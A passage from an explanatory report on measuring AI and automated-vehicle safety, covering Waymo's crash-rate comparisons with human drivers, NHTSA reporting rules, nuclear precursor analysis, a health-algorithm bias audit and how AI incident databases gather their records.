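This approach suits driverless cars best, because companies must report crashes and at least one of them publishes the miles its cars drive. NHTSA has required the reports since 2021, and its current rules are in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025. The order covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company has five days to report a crash if somebody died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag went off, or a driverless car's crash led to a tow. It must report lesser crashes of driverless cars the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if its car was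 the only vehicle involved or struck something. A company that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

The order runs for three years from its issue in April 2025. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form and announced plans to make it a permanent regulation. Several commenters had asked for more data. NHTSA refused to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies. It also declined to collect mileage, though it can still ask a company for it during an investigation. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, which lets it pick out crashes to investigate, and not as a means of comparing different companies' technology.

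The order therefore supplies only the numerator of a crash rate. As *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out, a system that drives more miles has more chances to have a reportable crash, so a company's count can rise as its business grows even if its cars become safer.

The reports also need a lot of cleaning before anyone can count them. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) started with 3,773 filings about automated cars and ended with 2,450 separate crashes, after removing repeated reports, parking-lot crashes and cases in which the system was off. The tow-away criterion is also misleading. Only the automated car was towed in 791 of those crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159. This is because operators send a tow truck whenever an automated car cannot resume driving by itself. Damage cannot explain the difference, since the automated car is usually standing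 still when the other vehicle hits it.

Changes to the order can also distort a trend. Before June 2025, companies had to report trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on a ramp. The new wording appears to exclude even a crash with a minor injury if nobody goes to hospital, another vehicle hit the driverless car, and the damage was slight. Waymo treats all crashes with an alleged injury as reportable, so its count may not have changed, but an analyst comparing companies across that date would have to check whether the change affected each company's count.

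### Waymo's comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's researchers have repeated a similar comparison as the cars have driven more miles. They divide the crashes in federal reports by the miles the cars drove with nobody at the wheel, then compare the result with a rate for human drivers in the same areas. They count every crash regardless of fault, and they include injuries to people in the Waymo car, in other vehicles and on foot.

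*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles to October 2023. Waymo's summary gives 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85%, while Jang cites 80%. Over that distance, a rate of 0.41 amounts to three crashes, and one more would lower the reduction from 85% to 80%.

The team had much more data for *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The study covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval, 87% to 99%), and its rate was not significantly higher for any crash type.

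Waymo's latest analysis extends to June 2026 and uses the same methods.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
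| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's overall rate corresponds to about 182 injury crashes, while the benchmark predicts more than 1,000. With 182 crashes, chance is no longer the main source of doubt. The exact Poisson interval for Waymo's rate is 0.58 to 0.78 per million, which would put the reduction between 79% and 85% if the benchmark were exact.

The human benchmark matters more, because it varies more than threefold between cities, while Waymo's own rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the crashes expected at the human rate. Even if the true human rate there were half of Waymo's estimate, the overall reduction would still be about 76%, down from 82%.

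### How analysts build the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They keep only the data for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's cars use. They leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars have so far driven too few miles for a statistical comparison.

Waymo then adjusts for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose that human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3. A taxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 5, the rate human drivers would have if they spread their miles in the same way. A fleet with 4 crashes per million miles would look worse than the city average even though it was safer than human drivers on the same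 streets. Waymo makes this calculation for many small areas. Crashes are also generally more frequent late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the official mileage is an annual average.

Another adjustment accounts for crashes that are not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 corrects for this and raises the rate by almost half. Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 crashes per million miles would then correspond to about 2.56 recorded crashes, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than this uncorrected figure. The 32% is a national figure with no agreed margin of error, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct the benchmark for airbag crashes, because it lacks an estimate of underreporting, and finds an 82% reduction in those crashes.

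The result also depends on the choice of human drivers. Waymo compares its cars with everybody on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. This is the right comparison for a city that wants to know how the cars change its present level of harm. Testing whether the software drives better than a sober, attentive person would require a stricter benchmark, but no one knows how many miles such people drive. Insurance data do allow a comparison with newer cars. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the average vehicle and 90% fewer than vehicles from the model years 2018 to 2021, so vehicle age explains little of the gap.

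### Who produced the figures

Waymo files the crash reports, supplies the mileage and employs the researchers who compare them, so it has an interest in every step. Outsiders can look up each crash it counts in the federal files, because Waymo publishes the identifiers, and the figures for human drivers come from the states. But no law requires Waymo to publish the mileage, and nobody outside the company appears to have audited it for these comparisons.

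Waymo's researchers raise the human crash rate to allow for unreported crashes. In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead removed from the driverless record the crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged 22% to be reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

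IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's latest figure. The two sources agree less on individual cities. For all police-reportable crashes, IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco and, from a small sample, a rate 4% higher than that of human drivers in Austin. Waymo reports reductions of 90% and 84% for those cities, but its figures cover only injuries and run to 2026. The safest conclusion is that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile, and that their advantage in minor crashes is smaller and less certain.

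IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions, so its study is an independent analysis of much the same data. It could not calculate rates for Cruise, which had 50 police-reportable crashes, or Zoox, which had 10, because neither company published the necessary mileage. Teoh and colleagues also warn that researchers cannot go on reading every description by hand as fleets grow. Jang gave that task to a language model, but it identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, because its answers tended to follow the framing of the operator who wrote the description.

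Empty cars complicate the comparison of injuries between driverless and human-driven crashes. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with nobody in the car. A crash can injure fewer people when one vehicle is empty, regardless of how well the software drives. Among crashes that met the same severity threshold, 28% of driverless ones caused an injury, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This makes it unlikely that empty cars explain most of the reduction. Some of the benefit may still arise because taxis often drive without passengers, and that part would disappear in a privately owned car with its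 owner on board.

### Using rates to narrow down causes

Analysts can argue that differences between rates carry information about causes, even if they accept the objection from systems-safety researchers that a rate on its own explains nothing. An engineer who learns that a fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles does not know what to repair. Doctors in the 1950s, however, linked smoking to lung cancer by comparing smokers with non-smokers, and people could act on the finding long before biologists could explain how smoke damages a cell.

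Breaking crashes down by type helps engineers see where the remaining injuries are concentrated. Waymo's benchmark predicts 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and its cars had 15. For front-to-rear injury crashes, the benchmark predicts 169 and Waymo's cars had 88, about half of all their injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Most of the remaining problem is therefore other vehicles hitting Waymo's cars from behind.

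Jang reached a similar result without mileage data, using a method called quasi-induced exposure. It assumes that a vehicle's chance of being hit from behind is proportional to how much it drives, so the number of times other vehicles hit it can be used in place of mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. The assumption fails if a driverless car brakes so abruptly that other vehicles hit it more often, in which case its low ratio would partly reflect bad driving. But Waymo's cars are struck less often per mile than human drivers' cars, which suggests that abrupt braking isn't a serious problem overall. It could still be a problem in particular situations, and an investigator would have to read the logs to find them.

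An analyst without mileage data can also compare the mix of crash types, which allows Jang to include every company that reports. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path is between a quarter and a half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. A share is weaker evidence than a rate, because it can fall simply because other types of crash become more common.

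Differences between operators point to causes that a study of one company would miss. Cruise and Waymo both ran driverless cars in San Francisco, where California's regulators collected their mileage. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Cruise's cars had more crashes per mile, though each company's rate was based on about a million miles or less. The city's steep streets and careless drivers cannot alone explain the difference, since both companies faced them. The explanation could lie in the software, in the staff who supported the cars, or in the hours and districts that each company chose.

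Comparisons between software versions would help engineers most but are the hardest to make. Waymo combines data from all its versions because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group. Suppose a new version doubled the injury crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Over 10 million miles, the old version would have an average of 6.7 injury crashes and the new one about 13. The 95% interval around 13 runs from 6.9 to 22.2, which barely excludes the old rate. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week could notice the change within weeks, while a small operator might take years, and some people would have been hurt by then. Waymo tests each version before release and uses crash rates as a check afterwards.

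Even a clear difference between versions may have a cause other than the software, since a company may release an update just as it enters a new city or as the weather changes. Assigning versions at random can remove this doubt. The pharmacy could have randomly sent half of its 8,000 questions about drug combinations to each version of the chatbot, with a pharmacist checking every answer before the customer saw it. At the rates it later observed, the old version would have given one or two dangerous answers and the new one about eight. Harder questions in winter could not have explained the difference, because both versions would have received them.

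## The case for combining causal models with statistics

If the pharmacy had assigned its customers' questions to the two versions at random, it would have learned that the update made the chatbot more dangerous, but not which fault the supplier had to repair. The investigator found the fault but could not tell how many dangerous answers it produced. People who favour combining the two methods regard such gaps as normal. Analysts can use an accident model to decide which events to count and to understand why their number might change, while investigators can use the counts to check whether the cause of one failure also matters in the thousands of cases that nobody has investigated.

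Analysts can combine causal models and statistics in at least four ways. They can sort many incidents by the categories of an accident model, attach probabilities to a causal model, test a diagnosis on data about a whole population, or estimate how likely it is that an AI system caused a particular harm. Sorting incidents requires only existing reports, while the other three require measurements of the system in use but can support stronger conclusions.

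### Sorting incidents by the categories of an accident model

An analyst can sort existing incident records by choosing an accident model, turning its terms into categories, assigning each report to one or more of them, and counting the results. Walsh and Schulker (2025), data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, did this with the terms of STAMP in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*. They used the part of the AI Incident Database that was already classified by type of harm, and concentrated on incidents in which a specific person, organisation or object suffered injury, loss or damage, or came very close to it.

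Walsh and Schulker derived 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards from 100 incidents. The most common losses were death or injury, and damage to property. These occurred mainly with AI systems that move, and the usual hazard was the machine failing to keep a minimum distance from something else. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits were also common. These occurred mainly with systems that support decisions in courts, workplaces and social services, and the usual hazards were the system imposing a sanction or withholding a benefit.

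Walsh and Schulker conclude that neither the losses nor the hazards are specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions that lead to them may be. Categories based on losses and hazards therefore remain useful as techniques change. A wrongly withheld benefit, for example, is the same loss whatever technique produced it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification by technique designed before the transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) would now put most incidents under "other". An engineer building a system to assess benefit claims can also use the list of losses and hazards as a starting point for STPA.

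The frequencies, however, depend on how often incidents are reported as well as how often they happen. Suppose that in one year 1,000 people wrongly lose a benefit and robots hit 100 people. If one in a hundred of the benefit cases reaches a database and half of the robot cases do, the database will contain 10 benefit cases and 50 robot cases. It will show five times as many robot cases as benefit cases, although there were actually a tenth as many. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news articles. Reporting bias can therefore easily produce such differences. Walsh and Schulker's sample also depended on which records someone had classified and on their own focus on tangible harm.

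Even a complete set of reports would not measure risk without a figure for exposure. Incident counts also leave out the size of each incident. The database's Incident 124 concerns a health-care model that affected millions of patients, but it counts the same as an incident in which a robot knocks over one pedestrian.

Another weakness of counting causes is that the count includes only failures. *The CASE Framework* (2026) sorted 62 failures of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks largely on their own, by the layers of a model for governing them in companies. It placed 52 under "control". This would be evidence that weak control causes failures only if weak control were less common among agents that worked well, and the study included no such agents. The study's count also fell from 37 incidents in 2025 to 11 in the first seven months of 2026, a drop of about half in the monthly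 rate, but delays in reporting could produce such a fall even if agents became no safer.

The rules for which incidents a study includes also affect the result. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorted 150 incidents in systems with several AI components into 23 ways of failing. The largest group, with 38 incidents, began in retrieval, the step where a system looks up documents for a model to use. But the study accepted only incidents with a documented root cause, so failures that nobody could explain are missing from the figures. Of the 150 incidents, 97 came from 12 open-source projects.

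Some compilers try to make the selection visible by recording how each event came to light. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) does this for its 487 records, which include real attacks, failures without an attacker, and researchers' demonstrations. An analyst can then check whether a category is large because attackers use it or because researchers like to demonstrate it. According to the registry's description, this sorting does not adjust for the selection, since it cannot restore the events that nobody discovered.

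These objections are about where the records come from, not about sorting them by cause. The pharmacy could sort its six dangerous answers by cause and divide the number in each group by the 8,000 conversations the pharmacist reread. This would give a rate for each cause, although with only six answers the rates would be very uncertain.

### Attaching probabilities to a causal model

An analyst who has a causal model of an accident can also estimate how often it will happen, even if it has never happened. The simplest tool is an event tree. It starts with an initiating event and branches at each later step, depending on whether a safeguard works or a person acts in a certain way. The probability of a path through the tree is the product of the probabilities along it.

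Suppose that a larger pharmacy chain's chatbot drafts 200 dangerous answers about drug combinations each year, and that the chain adds a filter that should block them. Each draft is a precursor, an event that completes part of the path to a severe accident.

| Step towards the loss | Probability, given the steps before | Cases left per year |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot drafts a dangerous answer | | 200 |
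| The filter misses it | 1 in 10 | 20 |
| The customer takes both drugs | 1 in 2 | 10 |
| The customer has a serious bleed | 1 in 50 | 0.2 |

Each precursor has a chance of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000, of becoming a loss. With 200 precursors a year, the expected number of losses is 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average. The chance of at least one loss in a given year is about 18%.

The chain can also use the tree to compare repairs. It would halve the expected losses by halving the number of dangerous drafts, halving the filter's misses, or persuading half of the customers to ask a pharmacist first, so it can choose the cheapest of the three.

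The estimate is only as reliable as its least certain input. The chain can measure the filter's performance in tests and take the risk of bleeding from medical studies, but it may have to guess how many customers follow the advice. If the combined chance is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000, the chain should expect two losses a year. Experience can rule out an error that large. Five years and 1,000 precursors without a loss would make a chance of 1 in 100 very hard to believe. A chance of 3 in 1,000 would be only just compatible with that record, since the probability of seeing no loss would be 5%. Chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 would both still be plausible.

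Safeguards may also fail together. The chain may have tested the filter by planting dangerous answers among ordinary questions, but in use the filter has to catch dangerous answers to the questions that confuse the chatbot. Suppose that one question in ten has unusual wording, such as a misspelt brand name. The filter misses 55% of the dangerous answers to these questions and 5% of the others, which gives the measured average of 10%. If unusual wording also makes the chatbot nine times as likely to give a dangerous answer, half of its dangerous answers will be to such questions. The filter will then miss 30% of all dangerous answers, and the expected losses will rise from 0.2 to 0.6 a year.

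A Bayesian network can represent this dependence. It is a diagram in which arrows connect variables, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Here, arrows would run from "unusual wording" to both "dangerous answer" and "filter misses". Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any complete set of circumstances. An investigator can also use the network to reason from effects back to causes. If a dangerous answer has got past the filter, there is a 92% probability that the question had unusual wording, so the investigator should check the wording first.

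The tables soon become too large to fill from data. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities unless the analyst makes simplifying assumptions, and experts will have to guess many of those probabilities. Leveson's objection that design flaws have no failure probabilities applies to the table entries for the chatbot, though less to those for the customers' behaviour.

The arrows in a causal diagram may also be wrong. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) explains that many causal diagrams can fit the same data. In its example, records of visa decisions might look identical whether or not an applicant's religion affected the outcome. The paper therefore advises modellers to use experiments and expert knowledge, and to examine their assumptions. An accident investigation can supply some of this knowledge. For example, the pharmacy's investigator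 can read the logs to see whether the chatbot skipped the instruction before it gave a dangerous answer.

Engineers can also add numbers to a control structure without assigning any probabilities. Kroll and colleagues describe adding quantified control dynamics, such as how quickly a command takes effect, to a STAMP model where necessary. For the Tempe crash, an engineer could compare the alert's timing with a person's reaction time to show that the alert came too late.

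### Precursor analysis in nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used event trees to assess precursors for more than four decades. In 1978 a review committee urged it to apply its risk models to partial failures at working plants. According to the National Academies, the NRC set up a programme in the summer of 1979 to do so, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The severe accident in these models is damage to the reactor core.

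NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. Companies that run nuclear plants must report certain events, and a contractor reads the reports, which have recently numbered 100 to 200 a year. About 85% drop out because they meet none of the screening criteria, which include a loss of outside power and the failure of an emergency cooling system. An analyst examines the rest and can dismiss some with a simple calculation. For a detailed analysis, the analyst adjusts the NRC's risk model of the plant to match what happened. In the model, event trees trace the possible accidents and fault trees supply the probabilities at the branches. The analyst calculates the chance of core damage, first assuming that the crew makes no attempt to recover failed equipment, and then considers what the crew could have restored or repaired. A colleague checks the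 work, and if the event qualifies as a precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment.

The calculation depends on the type of event. After an upset such as a sudden shutdown, the analyst estimates the probability that it would lead to core damage. If equipment was out of order but no upset occurred, the analyst estimates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand.

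In 1996 a storm cut off outside power to the Catawba plant, and one emergency generator could not supply its circuit for almost two and a half hours. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 2 in 1,000. It put the probability at 6 in 1,000 for the damaged reactor vessel head and other faults at Davis-Besse in 2002, the latest event on its list of significant precursors. A relief valve that failed to open at the South Texas Project in 2024 raised the probability of core damage by only 3 in a million, according to the NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025).

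Analysts also look for faults that overlapped, which a count of separate failures would miss. In one of the NRC's examples, an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it would not have worked at any time since the previous test. For five days of that month, the other generator was out of service for planned maintenance, so neither could have supplied emergency power.

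NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows what the weighting adds. Plants issued 165 reports in 2024, and analysts examined 24 of the reported events as possible precursors. Nine qualified, as did a tenth event for which there was no report. Over the decade to 2024, two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Simply counting precursors would have given these two the same weight as each of the other 72.

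The NRC found no significant trend in the number of precursors over the decade. This is only weak evidence that the risk was stable, because there were only two precursors of the most dangerous kind, far too few to reveal a trend.

The method also depends on how complete the models and reports are. Most of the plant models leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts assess those risks separately and more roughly. Plants do not usually have to report the failure of one piece of equipment when another can do the same job, so some overlapping faults may go unnoticed. If a model omits a path to core damage, an event on that path will seem harmless. The NRC therefore uses what it learns from events to correct the models.

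AI developers would find the NRC's precursor analysis hard to copy. The NRC has a risk model of every plant, and the law requires companies to report incidents. A chatbot's supplier may change the model every few weeks, and no one has a list of the ways a general-purpose chatbot could cause a disaster. Even for driverless cars, NHTSA refused to make companies report near misses. The National Academies also point out that the NRC's programme aims mainly to estimate the combined risk from all American plants. A similar estimate for AI would require competing developers to share their records. Precursor analysis is most likely to work for a narrow function where the possible harm is known, such as advice on drug combinations.

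### Testing a diagnosis on a whole population

In the third combination, an analyst predicts what pattern a suspected cause would produce in the data and checks for it. The analyst then changes only that cause and measures again. Researchers did this with the health-care model that used the cost of patients' care as a measure of their need.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the model's inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted, as well as the patients' medical records. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme that provided extra attention from nurses and doctors. It automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who could consider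 enrolling them.

The audit compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse results for blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function, so the gap did not come only from how doctors recorded diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

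These figures established the disparity but not its cause. The model did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore concluded that the disparity came from choosing cost as the quantity to predict.

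To test this, they trained three new models on the same hospital's data. The models had the same inputs and training procedure, and differed only in what they predicted.

| Quantity the model predicted | Black patients among the top 3% by score | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
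| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new model was worse at finding high-cost patients but better at finding sick ones.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients nationwide. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the inputs and the training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

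This is much better evidence for a cause than the disparity alone. If the model had lacked information about Black patients' health, a new target with the same inputs should have made little difference. Some of the improvement was predictable, however, because the new index included health, which the test also measured. The comparison also used past records, so it does not show that any patient received better care or lived longer.

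The experiment also does not show why Black patients cost less. Obermeyer and colleagues consider poverty, which can make it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, as well as discrimination and distrust of doctors. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. The manufacturer could correct its model without knowing how much each factor contributed, but a health service would need to know this to remove the difference in care.

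### What the CAST analysis added

Walsh and Schulker used CAST to examine why nobody had prevented or noticed the error. Their control structure includes the administrators who approved the model, the engineers who built it, the model itself and the doctors.

| Controller | Role in the loss | Walsh and Schulker's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect substitute for need | They could not see how the model worked and had no feedback on its effects |
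| Engineers | Chose cost as the substitute | They knew little of the medical and social context, lacked a better measure of need, and had no feedback from use |
| Model | Did not assign some patients with complex needs to the programme | It predicted future insurance claims rather than future needs |
| Doctors | Did not enrol some of these patients themselves | The model made some assignments automatically, and doctors trusted it and shared its bias |

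The hospital could have regarded its doctors as a safeguard, since they reviewed patients whose scores were too low for automatic selection. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Random choice among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, close enough to 19.2% that chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected little of the error, if any.

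The data do not show why the doctors made these choices. Walsh and Schulker attribute them to the doctors' trust in the model and the doctors' own bias, but enrolment also depended on administrative factors, such as which practice a patient attended. An investigator would need interviews or an experiment to separate these explanations, and the right fix depends on the answer. Walsh and Schulker suggest that the model could merely advise doctors, point out risk factors to them, or audit their decisions. They add that these arrangements would work only if the doctors did not share the model's bias.

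The analysis goes furthest beyond the audit in identifying missing feedback, since administrators, engineers and doctors had no regular information about how the model's decisions affected different groups. Walsh and Schulker propose tracking the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients, which is essentially the measure that had exposed the problem. They also recommend publishing anonymised results, choosing a different quantity to predict, and involving medical experts and people from varied backgrounds in the design. After retraining corrects this model's error, permanently tracking chronic conditions could reveal the next one, even if it is unrelated to cost.

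The audit measured the disparity, the experiments identified the faulty target, and the control structure suggested why it had stayed in use. The same order of work suits other systems. But Walsh and Schulker already knew the answer when they began, so the case does not show that CAST would have found the choice of cost as the target on its own.

### Estimating the probability that the AI caused a harm

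A customer who has been injured may ask whether the AI caused her injury in particular. Analysts can estimate the probability from the rates of harm with and without the system. Call these rates R₁ and R₀, and their ratio RR = R₁ / R₀. Of every R₁ harms that occur with the system, R₀ would have occurred anyway, so the excess is R₁ − R₀. As a fraction of all the harms that occur with the system, this is

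(R₁ − R₀) / R₁ = (RR − 1) / RR.

Suppose a chatbot's users have 300 serious bleeds in a year and would have had 100 without it. The ratio of actual to expected bleeds is 3, and the excess fraction is 200 / 300, or two thirds. If nothing else distinguishes one case from another, the probability that the chatbot caused any given bleed is also two thirds. American courts have sometimes looked for a ratio above 2 in cases about drugs and chemicals, because the excess fraction is then more than one half and causation is more likely than not.

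The figure of 100 must describe what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot. Taking it from people who never used the chatbot risks confounding, where the groups differ in some other way that affects the harm. If people who ask about drug combinations are sicker than average, they might have had 150 bleeds without the chatbot, and the true excess fraction would then be one half. Random assignment solves this problem, but a company could hardly justify giving customers unchecked medical advice just to get an estimate.

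The formula also assumes that the system never prevents the kind of harm being counted. Suppose instead that the chatbot's good advice prevents 50 of the original 100 bleeds and its bad advice causes 250 others. The total is still 300 and the ratio is still 3, but the chatbot has now caused five in six of the bleeds. The excess fraction is therefore only a minimum where a system may both cause and prevent harm. For Waymo's cars, whose injury crash rate is below the human benchmark, the formula gives a negative number, which can't be used to tell whether the software caused a particular crash. An investigator would have to establish that from the logs.

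A similar error occurs when the system brings forward harm that would have happened anyway. If the chatbot causes a customer to have a bleed in March instead of November, the year's total does not change, so the excess fraction leaves out the bleed the chatbot caused.

The result depends on which group the analyst puts the customer in. Suppose that 90 of the 300 bleeds were among people who take warfarin, and that this group would otherwise have had 10. Their ratio is 9 and their excess fraction is 89%. The remaining users had 210 bleeds and would otherwise have had 90, which gives an excess fraction of 57%. Taking the customer's warfarin use into account therefore raises her probability from 67% to 89%. A causal investigation helps the analyst choose the right group because it identifies which features of the case mattered to how the harm came about.

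Small numbers make the estimate unreliable even if all the assumptions hold. The first pharmacy's estimate that its update caused five in six of the later errors rested on six events. The 95% interval for the rate ratio runs from about 0.9 to 66, so the data are compatible with the update having caused none of the later errors or nearly all of them. For this customer, a log showing that the new version skipped its instruction would be much more informative than the ratio.

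If the probability that the AI caused a harm is two thirds, the probability that someone else caused it can still exceed one third, because many harms require several failures at once. Each failure can then count as a cause, since the harm would not have happened without it. In Tempe, the operator's inattention and the withheld braking were probably both causes of this kind. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a way to assign responsibility among AI agents, draws on 42 public records of robot accidents. In every accident with more than one failure, the harm required all of them, although investigators who look for missing safeguards might overlook a case in which either of two failures would have been enough alone.

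Lawyers and philosophers have studied harms with two sufficient causes because the usual test of causation, whether the harm would have happened without the cause, fails for them. If the chatbot and a misprinted leaflet both told a customer that the drugs were safe together, and she would have believed either one, removing only one of them would not have prevented her injury. Her injury would therefore not count toward the excess fraction for either the chatbot or the leaflet.

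## What counts from incident databases measure

Waymo's researchers know both the number of crashes and the exposure, and the pharmacy could work out its own figures from its logs. For most deployed AI systems, outsiders have only lists of incidents collected mainly from the news. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The yearly figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. The 55% rise from 2024 to 2025 does not by itself show that AI systems are becoming more dangerous.

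### How three collections find incidents

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in reports. Mengesha and colleagues count 5,866 submissions by the spring of 2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles about incidents they happen to come across, while some set up keyword alerts or search in other languages. An editor then checks whether the report describes an alleged harm or near miss in which an AI system played a part. An allegation is enough, so the database can include cases that an investigator would later reject.

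*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named individuals had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. The count therefore depends on what these people look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 109 records added to the database between February and April 2026. Many describe older events, because Atherton, one of the editors, had been searching news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe for cases the database had missed. One record concerns a 2023 video that reportedly misused the likeness of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić. Such additions raise the totals for past years.

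The OECD's monitor uses software instead of contributors and editors. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Finally, the software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a language model determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

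The OECD adopted this method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying its older records to match. Until it finishes, trends across that date partly reflect the change of method. The hazard category is also very broad. On 12 November 2026, the hazards listed on the OECD monitor's public site, *AIM*, included a US Federal Reserve governor's warning about job losses and a $30 million investment in a company that makes software for military drones.

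The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It covers controversies as well as harm. Its 2024 entries include reports that OpenAI had used YouTube videos to train a model and that scientific journals had published papers with AI-written introductions. Agarwal and Nene point out that neither would necessarily count as an incident elsewhere. They also found that 47% of the repository's incidents came from the United States.

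| Collection | Who finds the reports | Who admits them | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Contributors and editors | Editors | 362 incidents in 2025 |
| OECD monitor | A news-scanning service | Language models | 435 incidents in January 2026, and an average of 326 a month over six months |
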